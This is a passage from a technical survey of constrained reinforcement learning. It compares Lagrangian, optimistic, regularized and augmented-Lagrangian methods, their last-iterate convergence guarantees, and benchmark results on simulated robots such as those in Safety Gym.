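A simulated two-legged walker shows the same problem on a larger scale. It earns reward for walking but has to keep its height below a limit. The learning curve looks stable when averaged over several training runs, but in a single run the walker switches between walking upright, which breaks the limit, and lying on the ground, which earns little reward. The policy at the end of training is often one of these extremes. With ReLOAD, the walker learned to move forward on its knees.

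Moskovitz and colleagues chose this task and four others because standard methods oscillate on them. They trained eight runs per method and compared ReLOAD with the basic multiplier and PID control, among others. Each cell gives the reward, followed by the constraint violation:

| Task and limited quantity | Basic multiplier | PID control | ReLOAD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Walker, height | 361 / 5.5 | 463 / 49 | 592 / 39 |
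| Reacher (robot arm), speed | 450 / 117 | 440 / 98 | 962 / 210 |
| Walker, speed | 441 / 151 | 544 / 150 | 569 / 153 |
| Quadruped, torque | 567 / 558 | 655 / 603 | 768 / 615 |
| Humanoid, height | 686 / 577 | 538 / 484 | 650 / 521 |

ReLOAD earned the most reward of the three on four tasks, but it never had the lowest violation. On the height-limited walker, its violation was seven times that of the basic multiplier. On Reacher and the quadruped, it had the highest violation of any method tested. A version of ReLOAD without the limit on policy changes earned a reward of 850 on Reacher with a violation of only 74.

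Moskovitz and colleagues rank the methods by a weighted reward, which is the reward minus the constraint violation times an estimate of the optimal multiplier. ReLOAD scores highest on all five tasks. Its lead is clear on the height-limited walker (549, against 488 for the next best method) and on Reacher (938 against 894). On the speed-limited walker and the humanoid, the lead is smaller than the standard error of ReLOAD's result.

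The weighted reward is a poor test of whether a policy meets its limit. For a policy that exceeds the limit, the weighted reward equals the Lagrangian at λ*, and a policy can maximize that Lagrangian while violating the constraint. In the two-option problem, always choosing A scores 1 − 1 × 1/2 = 1/2, the same as the optimal policy, although its cost is twice the limit. Always choosing B, which is too cautious, scores 0. On Reacher, the estimated multiplier is so low that 100 units of violation reduce the score by only about 11.

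The PID comparison has a further weakness. Moskovitz and colleagues took two of the controller's gains, K_P and K_D, unchanged from the 2020 paper.

Results on an older set of constrained tasks, the Real-World RL Suite, were mixed. In the hardest setting for the quadruped, ReLOAD had a violation of 6 and a reward of 664, compared with 453 and 1,000 for a method with a fixed penalty. In an easier setting for the walker, ReLOAD had a violation of 26 and a reward of 977, compared with 0 and 982 for the fixed penalty. Moskovitz and colleagues found that the benchmark's creators had chosen extreme limits to avoid oscillations. If a limit is close to the lowest or highest possible cost, the multiplier moves mostly in one direction, so a method that damps oscillations has little to improve.

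The experiments support the claim that optimistic updates reduce oscillation and often find a useful compromise where other methods alternate between extremes. They do not show that the final neural policy satisfies its constraint.

### A linear rate for tabular policies

Ding and colleagues proved a stronger theorem for a method that updates the policy directly, the optimistic policy gradient primal-dual method. It keeps two versions of the policy and of the multiplier, one for predictions and one for the actual updates:

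1. Start from the actual policy and multiplier, and use the gradients from the previous prediction to compute a new prediction.
2. Measure the gradients at the new prediction.
3. Return to the actual policy and multiplier, and update them with the new gradients.

The policy is a table of action probabilities. Each update adds a multiple of the action values to the probabilities in a state, then projects the result back onto valid probabilities.

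Theorem 6 bounds the squared distance between the actual pair after t steps and the set of optimal pairs by

(1 / (1 + C))ᵗ

for a constant C > 0. This is a linear rate, which means that the error bound shrinks by a constant factor per step. The distance for the policy counts each state in proportion to how often the optimal policy visits it. Reward and cost then approach their optimal values at a similar speed, so the theorem covers the last iterate. By tightening the limit slightly, Ding and colleagues can also ensure that the final policy has no violation at all.

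The theorem assumes Slater's condition, a positive probability of starting in every state, and the same state visit frequencies for all optimal policies. The last assumption is connected to a difficulty specific to constrained problems, which is that a constrained MDP may have no policy that is optimal from every starting state. The problem therefore can't be solved as a separate small game in each state, as it often can when two players both act in an MDP. Ding and colleagues instead measure progress under the visit frequencies of an optimal policy.

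The constant C can be extremely small. For an environment with 10 equally likely starting states, four actions, γ = 0.99 and a slack of ξ = 10, the theorem allows a step size of at most 0.00000006. C also depends on a constant that reflects the geometry of the problem. If that constant is 1, C is below 10⁻³⁰, and halving the bound takes more than 10³⁰ steps. The linear rate therefore describes the shape of the convergence curve but gives no practical estimate of training time.

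Convergence was much faster in the paper's small experiments. With step sizes of 0.05, 0.1 and 0.2, the distance to the optimal policy fell along a nearly straight line on a logarithmic scale, as the theorem predicts. The largest step exceeds the theorem's limit, which is at most 1/8 for any discount factor even with only two actions, so the bound is evidently very pessimistic.

Ding and colleagues also compared four methods on one problem with a step size of 0.1. The optimistic method reached the highest reward and met the constraint with almost no oscillation. The natural policy gradient method of 2020 kept oscillating, and its final policy violated the constraint. Their regularized method settled at a slightly lower reward than the optimistic method. PID control hardly oscillated but ended far below the best reward, perhaps again because of the choice of gains.

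### Noise and nonlinearity

The guarantee for ReLOAD requires a Lagrangian that is linear in the variables the algorithm updates, which holds when those variables are occupancy measures. The theorem of Ding and colleagues allows a nonconcave objective but requires exact action values and a separate probability for every state and action. A neural policy meets neither set of conditions because its parameters affect reward and cost nonlinearly, one update changes its behavior in many states at once, and it learns from estimates.

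Estimation noise alone is enough to stop the final policy from converging, even in the game xy. Each optimistic step with step size η reduces the squared distance to the equilibrium by a fraction of about η². If the gradient estimates have independent errors with variance σ², the noise adds about η²σ² to the squared distance per step. The two effects balance when the average squared distance is about σ². A smaller η weakens both effects equally, so it slows training without making the final policy more accurate.

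Suppose each cost estimate in the two-option problem comes from 25 episodes and everything else is exact. Near p = 1/2, the estimate has a standard deviation of 0.1. The squared distance from the solution, about 0.01, divides equally between p and λ, so p fluctuates around 1/2 with a standard deviation of about 0.07. The final policy may well have a cost of 0.57 instead of 0.5. Using 100 episodes per estimate halves the fluctuation.

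Evaluating both value networks on the same sample may reduce part of this problem. If two successive estimates have independent errors, doubling one and subtracting the other gives an error with five times the variance of a single estimate. When both networks are evaluated on the same states and actions, they share some of the error, and the shared part is not amplified in this way. Errors in the value networks themselves remain, and Moskovitz and colleagues found that these strongly affect the result.

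Nonlinearity makes the prediction behind an optimistic step less reliable. In occupancy space, small steps change the gradients gradually, so the last change predicts the next one well. A neural policy can switch from walking upright to lying down within a few updates, and the previous change in cost is then a poor predictor of the next. Limiting each policy update makes the prediction more reliable, which fits the finding that ReLOAD failed without this limit on the two-state problem. But no theorem specifies how small the updates of a neural policy must be for its last iterate to converge.

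## Regularized and augmented Lagrangian methods with guarantees for the final policy, 2022 to 2026

Optimistic updates depend on predicting the next gradient, and a neural policy makes that prediction unreliable. Regularized methods instead take ordinary steps on a modified Lagrangian. Adding an entropy bonus for the policy and a quadratic term for the multiplier gives the Lagrangian a single saddle point, and small enough steps move toward this point instead of circling around it. But the saddle point is slightly biased away from the solution of the constrained problem, and reducing this bias slows training. Most theorems about the final policy since 2022 involve this trade-off. The augmented Lagrangian avoids the bias but makes each policy problem harder to solve.

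### A saddle point slightly out of place

In their 2023 paper, Ding and colleagues add two terms to the Lagrangian:

L_τ(π, λ) = R(π) − λ(C(π) − b) + τH(π) + (τ/2)λ²

H(π) is the discounted entropy of the policy's choices over an episode, and τ > 0 sets the strength of both terms. The policy still maximizes this function and the multiplier minimizes it. Entropy again gives each multiplier exactly one best policy, and the quadratic term gives each policy exactly one best multiplier.

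The quadratic term also causes a violation. If λ is positive at the saddle point and below its upper limit, the derivative of L_τ with respect to λ must be zero there, so

C(π) − b = τλ

The policy therefore exceeds the limit by τλ. Its reward is at least R* − τ log |A|/(1 − γ), where |A| is the number of actions. In the two-option problem, the saddle point is at p ≈ 0.596 and λ ≈ 0.96 when τ = 0.1, and p is about 0.51 when τ = 0.01.

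The game xy shows what the bias buys. If each player also has a quadratic term of strength τ, the factor by which plain simultaneous steps of size η multiply the squared distance changes from 1 + η² to

(1 − ητ)² + η²

This is below 1 only if η is less than about 2τ. The best choice, η ≈ τ, reduces the squared distance by a fraction of about τ² per step, which is 1 percent for τ = 0.1 and 0.01 percent for τ = 0.01. Reducing the bias to a tenth therefore takes a hundred times as many steps.

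Regularized updates are also less sensitive to noise than optimistic updates. Noisy estimates again add about η²σ² to the squared distance at each step, but when η is well below τ, each regularized step also removes a fraction of about 2ητ of that squared distance. The two effects balance at a squared distance of about ησ²/(2τ), so a smaller step size makes the final policy more accurate, which was not the case for optimistic updates.

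### The regularized method of 2023

Ding and colleagues update the policy and the multiplier at the same time:

π_{t+1}(a | s) ∝ π_t(a | s) · exp(ηQ_t(s, a))

λ_{t+1} = (1 − ητ)λ_t + η(C(π_t) − b), kept between 0 and 1/((1 − γ)ξ)

Q_t(s, a) is the expected total of r − λ_t c − τ log π_t after action a in state s. Since −log π_t grows without limit as an action's probability approaches zero, the method also keeps every probability above a small minimum.

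Their Theorem 2 tracks a combined distance Φ_t from the regularized saddle point. It consists of the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the ideal policy and the current one, weighted by how often the ideal policy visits each state, and half the squared error of the multiplier. The theorem states that

Φ_{t+1} ≤ e^(−ητt) Φ₁ + Mη/τ

where M is a constant that depends on γ, ξ and the number of actions, among other things. The errors in reward and cost are of order √Φ_t, plus the bias from τ. An error of ε therefore requires η/τ to be of order ε². Ding and colleagues choose τ of order ε² and η of order ε⁴. The exponent ητ is then of order ε⁶, and training needs on the order of 1/ε⁶ steps, up to logarithmic factors.

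Training against a tighter limit, b − δ, can remove the remaining violation. In the two-option problem with τ = 0.1, a training limit of 0.4 puts the regularized saddle point at p = 1/2 and λ = 1, because the excess over the training limit, τλ = 0.1, equals the margin δ. Tightening the limit did not help the unregularized loop, whose policies kept alternating between A and B.

Ding and colleagues prove that for small enough ε, some δ gives a final policy with no constraint violation and a reward within ε of R*. In practice, the right δ depends on the unknown optimal multiplier and on how far training has converged.

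### Counting every violation during training

A guarantee for the final policy does little to limit constraint violations during learning, which matter if a robot learns in the real world. Müller, Alatur and colleagues therefore used regularization in *Truly No-Regret Learning in Constrained MDPs* (2024) to bound the strong violation while learning in an unknown environment, without knowing a safe policy in advance. Their bound grows as T^0.93 over T episodes, so the bound on the average violation per episode falls only as T^−0.07, and reducing it tenfold takes about 10¹⁴ times as many episodes. Kitamura and colleagues improved the exponent from 0.93 to 6/7 in 2024, but a tenfold reduction still takes ten million times as many episodes.

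Zuo, Wang and He (2026), in *Near-Constant Strong Violation and Last-Iterate Convergence for Online CMDPs*, stop this growth with an algorithm called FlexDOME. It tightens the limit by a margin δ_t that starts large, while the algorithm knows little about the environment, and shrinks over time. They bound the violation in episode t by

max(0, E_t + Bτ_t − δ_t)

where E_t covers incomplete convergence and estimation errors, Bτ_t is the bias from regularization, and B is a constant. Both τ_t and δ_t shrink in proportion to t^(−1/6), apart from a logarithmic factor in δ_t, while the step size shrinks as t^(−5/6). No error term shrinks more slowly than the margin, so with large enough constants the margin eventually covers all of them. Earlier methods with a tightened limit, such as that of Bai and colleagues, only needed the total margin to offset the total error. FlexDOME's margin has to cover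 the error in each late episode separately.

The strong violation then stays bounded, up to logarithmic factors, however long training lasts. But the margin lowers the reward, and the sum of all positive reward shortfalls grows as T^(5/6). Zuo and colleagues also prove that after about 1/ε⁴ steps, the final policy has no violation and a reward within a multiple of ε of the optimum. They need fewer steps than Ding and colleagues because they bound the bias by a multiple of τ, which allows τ to be of order ε and η of order ε³.

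The bound on the strong violation can still be enormous, because it allows the largest possible violation in each of the first N episodes, where N is of order (H³C_B)³ log^(3/2)(H³C_B). Here H is the length of an episode and C_B depends on the size of the problem. For H = 5 and C_B = 1, N is about 20 million, ignoring constants.

Zuo and colleagues tested FlexDOME on random problems with 20 states, five actions and episodes of five steps. They multiplied the theoretical margin by 10⁻⁵ because it was too cautious. FlexDOME kept violations near zero, while the method of Kitamura and colleagues oscillated and accumulated more violations. With a fixed limit, FlexDOME lost slightly more reward than that method. Without regularization, FlexDOME oscillated again. The tests support the design but do not confirm the theorem, which requires the larger margin.

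### The augmented Lagrangian

Lu, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Augmented Lagrangian Method for Last-Iterate Convergence for Constrained MDPs*, published in May, penalize the squared violation instead of regularizing the policy and multiplier. With one constraint, the augmented Lagrangian is

L_β(π, λ) = R(π) − (β/2) max(0, C(π) − b + λ/β)² + λ²/(2β)

where β > 0 is the penalty weight. Unless the cost is far below the limit, this equals the ordinary Lagrangian minus (β/2)(C(π) − b)².

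The squared term solves the problem that the optimal multiplier may not select an optimal policy. When the duality gap is zero, no policy has an ordinary Lagrangian above R* at λ*. If λ* is positive, the squared term lowers the augmented Lagrangian of every policy whose cost differs from b to below R*. Any policy that maximizes the augmented Lagrangian at λ* must therefore have a cost of exactly b and a reward of R*. The squared term introduces no bias, so β can stay finite.

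The algorithm alternates between finding a nearly optimal policy for the current λ and updating

λ ← λ + (β/2) max(C(π) − b, −λ/β)

When the policy is above the limit, this is the basic update with step size β/2. When it is below the limit, a single update can at most halve the multiplier, so one policy far below the limit cannot reduce the penalty to zero.

In the two-option problem, the best policy for a given λ is p = 1/2 + (1 − λ)/β, provided this lies between 0 and 1. Each update then halves the multiplier's distance from 1. With β = 10 and an initial multiplier of 0, the first three values of p are 0.6, 0.55 and 0.525, and after ten updates p is within 0.0001 of 1/2.

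The policy problem is harder than before because its effective reward depends on the policy itself:

r − max(0, λ + β(C(π) − b)) c

The effective multiplier is λ plus a term proportional to the current violation, as in PI control. The reward function therefore changes as the policy's cost changes. The usual convergence proofs do not apply because the Bellman equation, which standard algorithms use to compute action values, assumes a fixed reward.

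Lu and colleagues solve the policy problem in each round with projected Q-ascent, the kind of policy update that the optimistic method of Ding and colleagues also uses. Their analysis allows an error of order 1/t² in round t, which takes on the order of t² policy steps to reach. After T rounds, the errors in reward and cost are of order 1/√T, so reaching an error of ε takes on the order of 1/ε² rounds. Summing t² over these rounds gives a total of order 1/ε⁶ policy steps. At ε = 0.01, ignoring constants, the method needs 10,000 rounds, and the last round alone takes 100 million policy steps.

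The proof also assumes that every state has a positive starting probability, so the theorem does not apply to a robot that always starts at its charging station. The bound for projected Q-ascent grows with the inverse square of the smallest starting probability. This factor is 10⁸ if training starts uniformly at random in one of 10,000 states.

On a small grid world with a cliff, Lu and colleagues' augmented Lagrangian method and Ding and colleagues' regularized method both converged to the best feasible reward without noticeable oscillation, while Müller and colleagues' method failed to reach the optimum. In a second test, policies used 60 features instead of a separate parameter for each state and action. The augmented Lagrangian method still converged, but the version of Ding and colleagues' method for such policies performed poorly despite its comparable guarantee. PPO with an adaptive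 multiplier has no guarantee but did about as well as the augmented Lagrangian method. Lu and colleagues also applied their method to neural policies on simulated robots, where the theorem does not hold.

### From dual descent to a single loop

Entropy alone can also give dual descent a single final policy. Ying, Ding and Lavaei took this route in *A Dual Approach to Constrained Markov Decision Processes with Entropy Regularization* (2022). In the two-option problem, adding τ times the entropy replaces the dual function's corner at λ = 1 with a smooth curve:

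d_τ(λ) = λ/2 + τ ln(1 + e^((1 − λ)/τ))

Ordinary gradient descent on λ can now converge, and the final multiplier determines one policy. The constraint has not changed, so the exact solution satisfies it. Ying and colleagues used accelerated gradient descent and needed about 1/ε² policy gradient evaluations. Gladin and colleagues (2023) reduced this to about log(1/ε), but Lu and colleagues note that this rate holds only when ε is very small. Both methods need the computationally intensive inner loop of dual descent and assume that training can start in any state.

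The October 2026 paper by Lu and colleagues removes the assumption about starting states and then the inner loop. Its algorithm has three steps:

1. Starting from the previous policy, take K steps of an entropy-regularized natural policy gradient for the reward r − λc.
2. Update the multiplier: λ ← (1 − ημ)λ + η(C(π) − b), projected onto a bounded interval, where μ is the weight of an optional quadratic term.
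3. After the last update, solve the policy problem once more for the final λ and return that policy.

The third step takes only about log(1/ε) policy steps, but the policy it returns is not the last one from the loop. When μ = 0, that policy is based on the average of all multipliers rather than the last one. It is still a single policy that an engineer can deploy and test. Basing the policy on a multiplier is safe because entropy gives each multiplier only one best policy. However, that policy can be very sensitive to λ. With τ = 0.01 in the two-option problem, an error of 0.001 in λ changes p by about 0.025.

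If the inner loop is accurate and μ = 0, the total number of policy steps is of order 1/ε⁴, up to logarithmic factors. With τ and μ both of order ε, the quadratic term lowers this to 1/ε², because it adds curvature to the dual function and makes the error in λ shrink by a constant fraction per update.

Setting K = 1 gives a primal-dual method, whose policy lags behind the best response to λ. Lu and colleagues measure this lag by the errors in action values and log-probabilities. For one constraint, they show that

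lag_{t+1} ≤ ((1 + γ)/2) · (lag_t + 2|λ_{t+1} − λ_t|/(1 − γ)²)

Each policy step shrinks the existing lag, by a factor of 0.995 when γ = 0.99, and each change in the multiplier λ adds to it. If λ moves by at most v per update, the bound on the lag settles at about four million times v. This is the slow-multiplier argument of 2005 with explicit numbers instead of a limit. It gives a total of about 1/ε⁵ steps.

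A good starting policy improves the rate. Close to the best response, one policy step roughly squares the error L in the log-probabilities. If the multiplier does not move and γ = 0.99, the new error is at most 99L². An error of 0.001 then falls to about 0.0001 and next to 0.000001. The bound is useful only if L is below about 0.01, so the algorithm first has to solve the policy problem accurately for the initial multiplier. After that, it needs on the order of

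1/ε^(2 + 3/2^K)

policy steps. The exponent is 3.5 for K = 1, 2.75 for K = 2 and 2.375 for K = 3, so a few policy steps per multiplier update bring most of the benefit of dual descent.

In tabular experiments, Lu and colleagues compared the version with K = 1 against five earlier methods. They tuned each by grid search and required a final violation of at most 0.001. Their method converged fastest and did not oscillate. They leave tests on large control tasks to future work.

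### The rates compared

The October paper also compares earlier final-policy theorems. The table below leaves out the optimistic methods and converts each rate to a number of policy gradient evaluations at ε = 0.01, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors. "Coverage" means that every state must have a positive starting probability.

| Analysis | Policy class | Constraints | Rate | At ε = 0.01 | Coverage |
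|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ying and colleagues | tabular | several | 1/ε² | 10⁴ | yes |
| Gladin and colleagues | tabular | several | log(1/ε) | about 5 | yes |
| Ding and colleagues | tabular | one | 1/ε⁶ | 10¹² | yes |
| Müller and colleagues | tabular, fixed episode length | several | 1/ε¹⁰ | 10²⁰ | no |
| Lu and colleagues, May | tabular | several | 1/ε⁶ | 10¹² | yes |
| Lu and colleagues, October, accurate inner loop | tabular | several | 1/ε² | 10⁴ | no |
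| Lu and colleagues, October, K = 1 | tabular | several | 1/ε^3.5 | 10⁷ | no |
| Ding and colleagues | log-linear | one | 1/ε⁶ | 10¹² | no |
| Lu and colleagues, May | log-linear | several | 1/ε⁶ | 10¹² | yes |
| Lu and colleagues, October, K = 1 | log-linear | several | 1/ε^3.5 | 10⁷ | no |

Ding and colleagues would dispute their tabular row, because they state that their regularized method needs no exploratory starting distribution and that the theory extends readily to several constraints.

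The constants matter at least as much as the exponents, which describe how the work grows as ε shrinks but not how long a training run takes. In the October analysis, the dual function's slope can change at a rate of up to 1/(τ(1 − γ)³) for one constraint. With γ = 0.99 and τ = 0.01, this is 10⁸, so the multiplier's step size can be at most about 2 × 10⁻⁸. If μ is also 0.01, halving the bound on the multiplier's error takes about seven billion updates, far more than the 10,000 in the table.

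### What a restricted policy class costs

Two other papers cover general differentiable policies, including some neural networks. *Last-Iterate Global Convergence of Policy Gradients for Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Montenegro et al., 2024) regularizes only the multiplier and allows several constraints. The October comparison lists its rate as 1/ε⁶ gradient evaluations for general policies. *Last-Iterate Convergence of General Parameterized Policies in Constrained MDPs* (Mondal and Aggarwal, 2024) counts samples from the environment instead, and lists the method of Montenegro et al. at 1/ε⁷ samples. Its own method regularizes both the policy and the multiplier. With one constraint and a policy class that introduces no error, it needs 1/ε⁴ samples, or 10⁸ at ε = 0.01. The sampling procedure tries every action from the same state, so it needs a simulator that can return to that state.

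If the class does introduce an error, their Theorem 1 bounds both the reward shortfall and the violation of the final policy by a multiple of

ε + (ε_bias)^(1/6)

in expectation. More training reduces only the first term. If ε_bias is 0.01, the second is 0.46. Lowering it to 0.1 requires an ε_bias of 10⁻⁶, and lowering it to 0.01 requires 10⁻¹².

The sixth root comes from regularization. With a restricted class, the bound on Φ contains an additional term of order √ε_bias/τ, because weaker regularization corrects errors in the policy updates less strongly. This term adds √(√ε_bias/τ) to the errors in reward and cost, while the bias from regularization adds τ. A smaller τ therefore reduces the bias but increases the other contribution. The two are equal when τ is the sixth root of ε_bias, and Mondal and Aggarwal use this value when ε is smaller than it.

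Other papers instead state how small ε_bias must be for a final error of order ε:

| Analysis | What ε_bias measures | Requirement | At ε = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lu and colleagues, October | largest error in the action values | ε⁴ | 10⁻⁴ |
| Mondal and Aggarwal | mean squared error in the advantages | ε⁶ | 10⁻⁶ |
| Ding and colleagues | mean squared error in the action values | ε⁸ | 10⁻⁸ |
| Lu and colleagues, May | error in representing the updated policy | ε¹⁶ | 10⁻¹⁶ |

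The last requirement is stated here as in the October paper. The May paper prints it as 1/ε¹⁶, which would hardly restrict anything. The May paper also defines ε_bias with a cross-entropy loss, which stays positive whenever the target policy is random, even if the policy class can represent that policy exactly. Using the KL divergence instead corrects this.

These thresholds are not directly comparable. A mean squared error of 10⁻⁸ corresponds to a typical error of 10⁻⁴, the same size as the October threshold. But the October threshold must hold for every state-action pair, not just on average, so it is not a weaker condition than that of Ding and colleagues, although Lu and colleagues present it as an improvement. Mondal and Aggarwal allow a typical error of 10⁻³. The May paper's limit of 10⁻¹⁶ on KL divergence means that action probabilities can differ by only about 10⁻⁸. All of these requirements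 are strict when action values can be as high as 100.

The October paper needs its worst-case condition, but in return it avoids a dependence on which states the policy visits. It fits the action values on a fixed set of state-action pairs, chosen from the features before training. With 60 features, it needs at most 1,830 pairs, and the fitting error elsewhere is at most of order √60 times ε_bias. This construction does not carry over to neural networks, because they have no such fixed features.

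Ding and colleagues' error term already includes the effect of any duality gap within the restricted class, so they do not have to assume that the gap is zero. This makes their theorem more relevant to neural policies than one that needs that assumption, but it helps only if ε_bias is small. Mondal and Aggarwal cite a result for two-layer networks in which the approximation error shrinks as m^(−1/8), where m is the number of hidden units, and suggest using it in place of an unknown ε_bias. The error floor is then m^(−1/48). Constants aside, it is 0.75 for a million hidden units, and reducing it to 0.1 would take 10⁴⁸ units. An actual network may do far better than this bound guarantees.

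### Whether a deep network meets the assumptions

Mondal and Aggarwal define ε_bias through compatible function approximation. The natural policy gradient fits a linear function to the advantages of the actions, using the score ∇log π_θ(a | s) as its features. These features are called "compatible" because they come from the policy itself. ε_bias is an upper bound on the squared error of this fit on the states and actions of the regularized optimal policy, and the bound must hold for every θ and every allowed multiplier. A wide network has many features and may fit well, but as with log-linear policies, a good fit in the states that training visits does not ensure a small ε_bias.

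Their other main assumption is Fisher non-degeneracy. The Fisher matrix F(θ) is the average of the score times its own transpose, and all its eigenvalues must be at least a constant μ_F > 0 for every θ. Any change in the parameters must therefore noticeably change the action probabilities in states the policy visits. The least-squares fit then has a unique solution, which stochastic gradient descent approaches quickly.

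In the two-option problem with p = 1/(1 + e^(−θ)), the Fisher matrix is the single number p(1 − p), which approaches zero as the policy becomes deterministic. Restricting θ to between −5 and 5 keeps this number above 0.0066. With ε = τ = 0.01, the theorem then prescribes about 83,000 inner steps for each policy update, although the policy has only one parameter.

Mondal and Aggarwal state that softmax policies satisfy the assumption if their parameters stay within a finite interval. This is true for the single parameter above, but not for the usual softmax with one score per action, because adding the same number to every score leaves all probabilities unchanged, so F always has an eigenvalue of zero. In their October paper, Lu and colleagues cite a proof by Ni and Kamgarpour that the assumption fails for log-linear policies.

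Standard deep networks violate the assumption for the same reason. A common hidden unit, the rectified linear unit (ReLU), outputs its input if it is positive and zero otherwise. Doubling the weights into such a unit, including its bias, and halving the weights out of it does not change the network's output. The parameters can therefore move in a direction that affects no action probability, regardless of the network's size or training time. With smooth units such as tanh, the problem arises at particular parameter values, for instance when all the weights out of a unit are zero, so the weights into it have no effect, and the assumption has to hold at those values too.

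A weaker assumption that ignores such redundant directions might be enough, since the ideal update already uses a pseudoinverse of F, but Theorem 1 does not cover that case. Implementations often add a small multiple of the identity matrix to F, which makes every eigenvalue positive but also changes the direction of the update. The theorem does not bound the resulting error.

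## Trained networks under constraints, from Safety Gym to language models, 2019 to 2026

Standard deep networks generally do not satisfy the assumptions of the theorems about the final policy. Their final policies can still stay within the cost limit, but how often they do has to be measured in experiments. Most of the evidence comes from simulated robots, and it depends heavily on which policies the experimenters score and how they average the results. Safety constraints have more recently been applied to language models, whose usual training objective removes one of the main theoretical difficulties.

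### Three scores for one training run

In November 2019, OpenAI released a suite of robot tasks for measuring progress toward agents that respect constraints while they train (*Safety Gym*, 2019). In *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Ray, Achiam and Amodei combined three robots, three tasks and two densities of obstacles into 18 constrained environments. Each step with an unsafe contact adds 1 to the episode's cost. Their experiments limited the average cost to 25 per episode, so the robot could be in unsafe contact for at most 2.5 percent of its 1,000 steps on average.

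Ray and colleagues recommend three scores: the reward of the final policy, its cost, and the cost rate, which is the total cost of training divided by the number of steps. The final policy's cost corresponds to the last-iterate claims in the theory. The cost rate corresponds to the averaged claims, because multiplying it by the episode length gives the average cost of an episode over training. If every policy collects the same number of steps, this is also the expected cost of the mixture policy. Ray and colleagues acknowledge that a run with large swings in cost can have the same cost rate as a steady one.

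They trained each algorithm three times per environment. The two simpler robots collected 30 episodes between policy updates and the four-legged robot 60. To compare environments, they divided each score by that of PPO without a constraint, whose reward and cost they averaged over the last five batches of training. For the violation, the formula is

max(0, C − 25) / (C_PPO − 25)

where C is the run's cost at the end of training and C_PPO that of unconstrained PPO. A score of 0 means that the run met the limit, and 1 means that it exceeded the limit by as much as PPO did. Because the formula takes the positive part for each run, a cautious run cannot offset an unsafe one. The averages over all 18 environments were:

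| Method | Reward | Violation | Cost rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO without a constraint | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| PPO-Lagrangian | 0.240 | 0.026 | 0.245 |
| TRPO-Lagrangian | 0.331 | 0.018 | 0.265 |
| CPO | 0.784 | 0.593 | 0.646 |

The two Lagrangian methods use an adaptive multiplier. Constrained Policy Optimization (CPO), an earlier method by Achiam and colleagues, instead calculates its penalty from scratch at every policy update. Ray and colleagues were surprised that CPO did so much worse than the Lagrangian methods, since the original CPO paper had reported the opposite ranking. They attribute the result to approximation errors in CPO and conclude that Lagrangian methods "more-or-less reliably enforce constraints".

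A violation score of 0.026 is small. In an environment with a cost limit of 25, where unconstrained PPO has a cost of 100, it corresponds to exceeding the limit by about 2 on average. But the score is an average over 54 runs, whose individual scores add up to 1.4. All the runs could have exceeded their limits slightly, or 53 could have met their limits while one exceeded its limit by more than unconstrained PPO did.

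Some of these policies met the limit but earned very little reward. On the four-legged robot, PPO-Lagrangian had a violation of 0.021 and a reward of 0.0, although unconstrained PPO learned to walk. TRPO-Lagrangian did much better on the simplest robot, earning 0.565 of the unconstrained reward with a violation of 0.014. *GUARD* (2023), a later benchmark with more types of robot, also ranks Lagrangian methods first on safety and CPO-based methods second, but notes that Lagrangian methods had trouble earning reward with robot arms.

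### Why averages tend to land near the limit

An average cost close to the limit is weak evidence that the theory's assumptions hold. The basic update accumulates violations in the multiplier, so if the multiplier ends a long run at a moderate value, the average cost must be near the limit or below it. This is true even without a zero duality gap or a rich policy class, and even if no individual policy is near the limit. The argument is not exact for programs that update the multiplier with Adam, which rescales each step according to recent gradients, but the feedback works in the same direction.

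An average over the end of training can therefore hide an oscillating run. Spoor and colleagues score each run on the last 5 percent of its 35 million steps, which covers about 88 successive policies at 20,000 steps per batch. If the limit is 25 and the cost switches between 0 and 50 every 10 batches, the average over 88 batches lies between about 22.7 and 27.3, depending on where in the cycle training stops. Ten such runs might be reported as 25 ± 2, even though every final policy has a cost of either 0 or 50.

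Averaging across runs can also hide oscillations, as with the simulated walker of Moskovitz and colleagues, because runs rarely oscillate in sync. A low average with a small spread is consistent with steady policies, but only the curves of individual runs or a test of each final policy can confirm that the policies are steady.

*Revisiting Safe Exploration in Safe Reinforcement learning* (2024) notes that many benchmarks compare the reward and cost of the final policy. The data used for this comparison vary, however. In *Sauté RL*, Sootla and colleagues saved policies and validated them in separate episodes, but they used training data for their comparison with PID control because Stooke and colleagues had used it. Zhang and colleagues' headline figure for their controller, a reduction in violations of "up to 74%", is the best case among their comparisons.

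### Fixed and adaptive multipliers on eight tasks

Spoor and colleagues also measured how well a fixed multiplier works. On each of their eight Safety-Gymnasium tasks, they trained ten policies at each of 25 multipliers between 0.1 and 10. They used the results to pick a multiplier for each cost limit and compared it with the two adaptive updates. The fixed multiplier met the limit in 9 of 16 settings. PI control also met it in 9, and the basic update met it in 12.

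Part of the error comes from the search for the optimal multiplier. Neighboring values in the grid differ by 21 percent, and Spoor and colleagues attribute some of the misses to their smoothing of the measured curves. On one navigation task with a limit of 25, for example, the chosen multiplier led to a cost of only 4.75. An adaptive multiplier does not depend on such a curve, because it responds to the policy's actual cost.

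Outcomes at a fixed multiplier also varied widely. For the half-cheetah robot with a limit of 400, the average cost was 284 and the standard deviation was 428. Such a spread would be expected if different runs ended with very different policies that are almost equally good at that multiplier. Unreliable training could also produce it, so it does not prove that several policies maximize the Lagrangian.

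The standard deviations show that some runs breached the limit even where the average met it. If costs lie between 0 and the limit b and have mean m, their standard deviation is at most √(m(b − m)), or about 5 percent more for a sample estimate from ten runs. For the half-cheetah with a limit of 25, the basic update had a mean cost of 22.3, so the standard deviation could be at most 8.2 if every run met the limit, but the reported value is 15.1. If this is the spread across runs, as the discussion in the paper implies, at least one run ended above the limit. The same calculation shows a breach in 5 of the 12 settings where the basic update met the limit on average, and the other 7 may contain breaches that it cannot detect.

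Spoor and colleagues draw a similar conclusion from the spread and ask whether engineers should train against stricter limits. A stricter limit would make such a breach less likely if final policies' costs cluster around the training limit. It would help less if policies jump between two extremes, as in the two-option problem.

Their measurements also allow an indirect check of the theory. Plotting reward against cost for all the fixed multipliers gives an estimate of the best reward at each cost limit. In theory, this curve is concave when every stochastic policy is available, so it can only become flatter as the allowed cost rises. The curve for the one-legged hopper fits this prediction for most of its range. It is steep up to a cost of about 25 and then flatter, but it becomes steep again above about 300.

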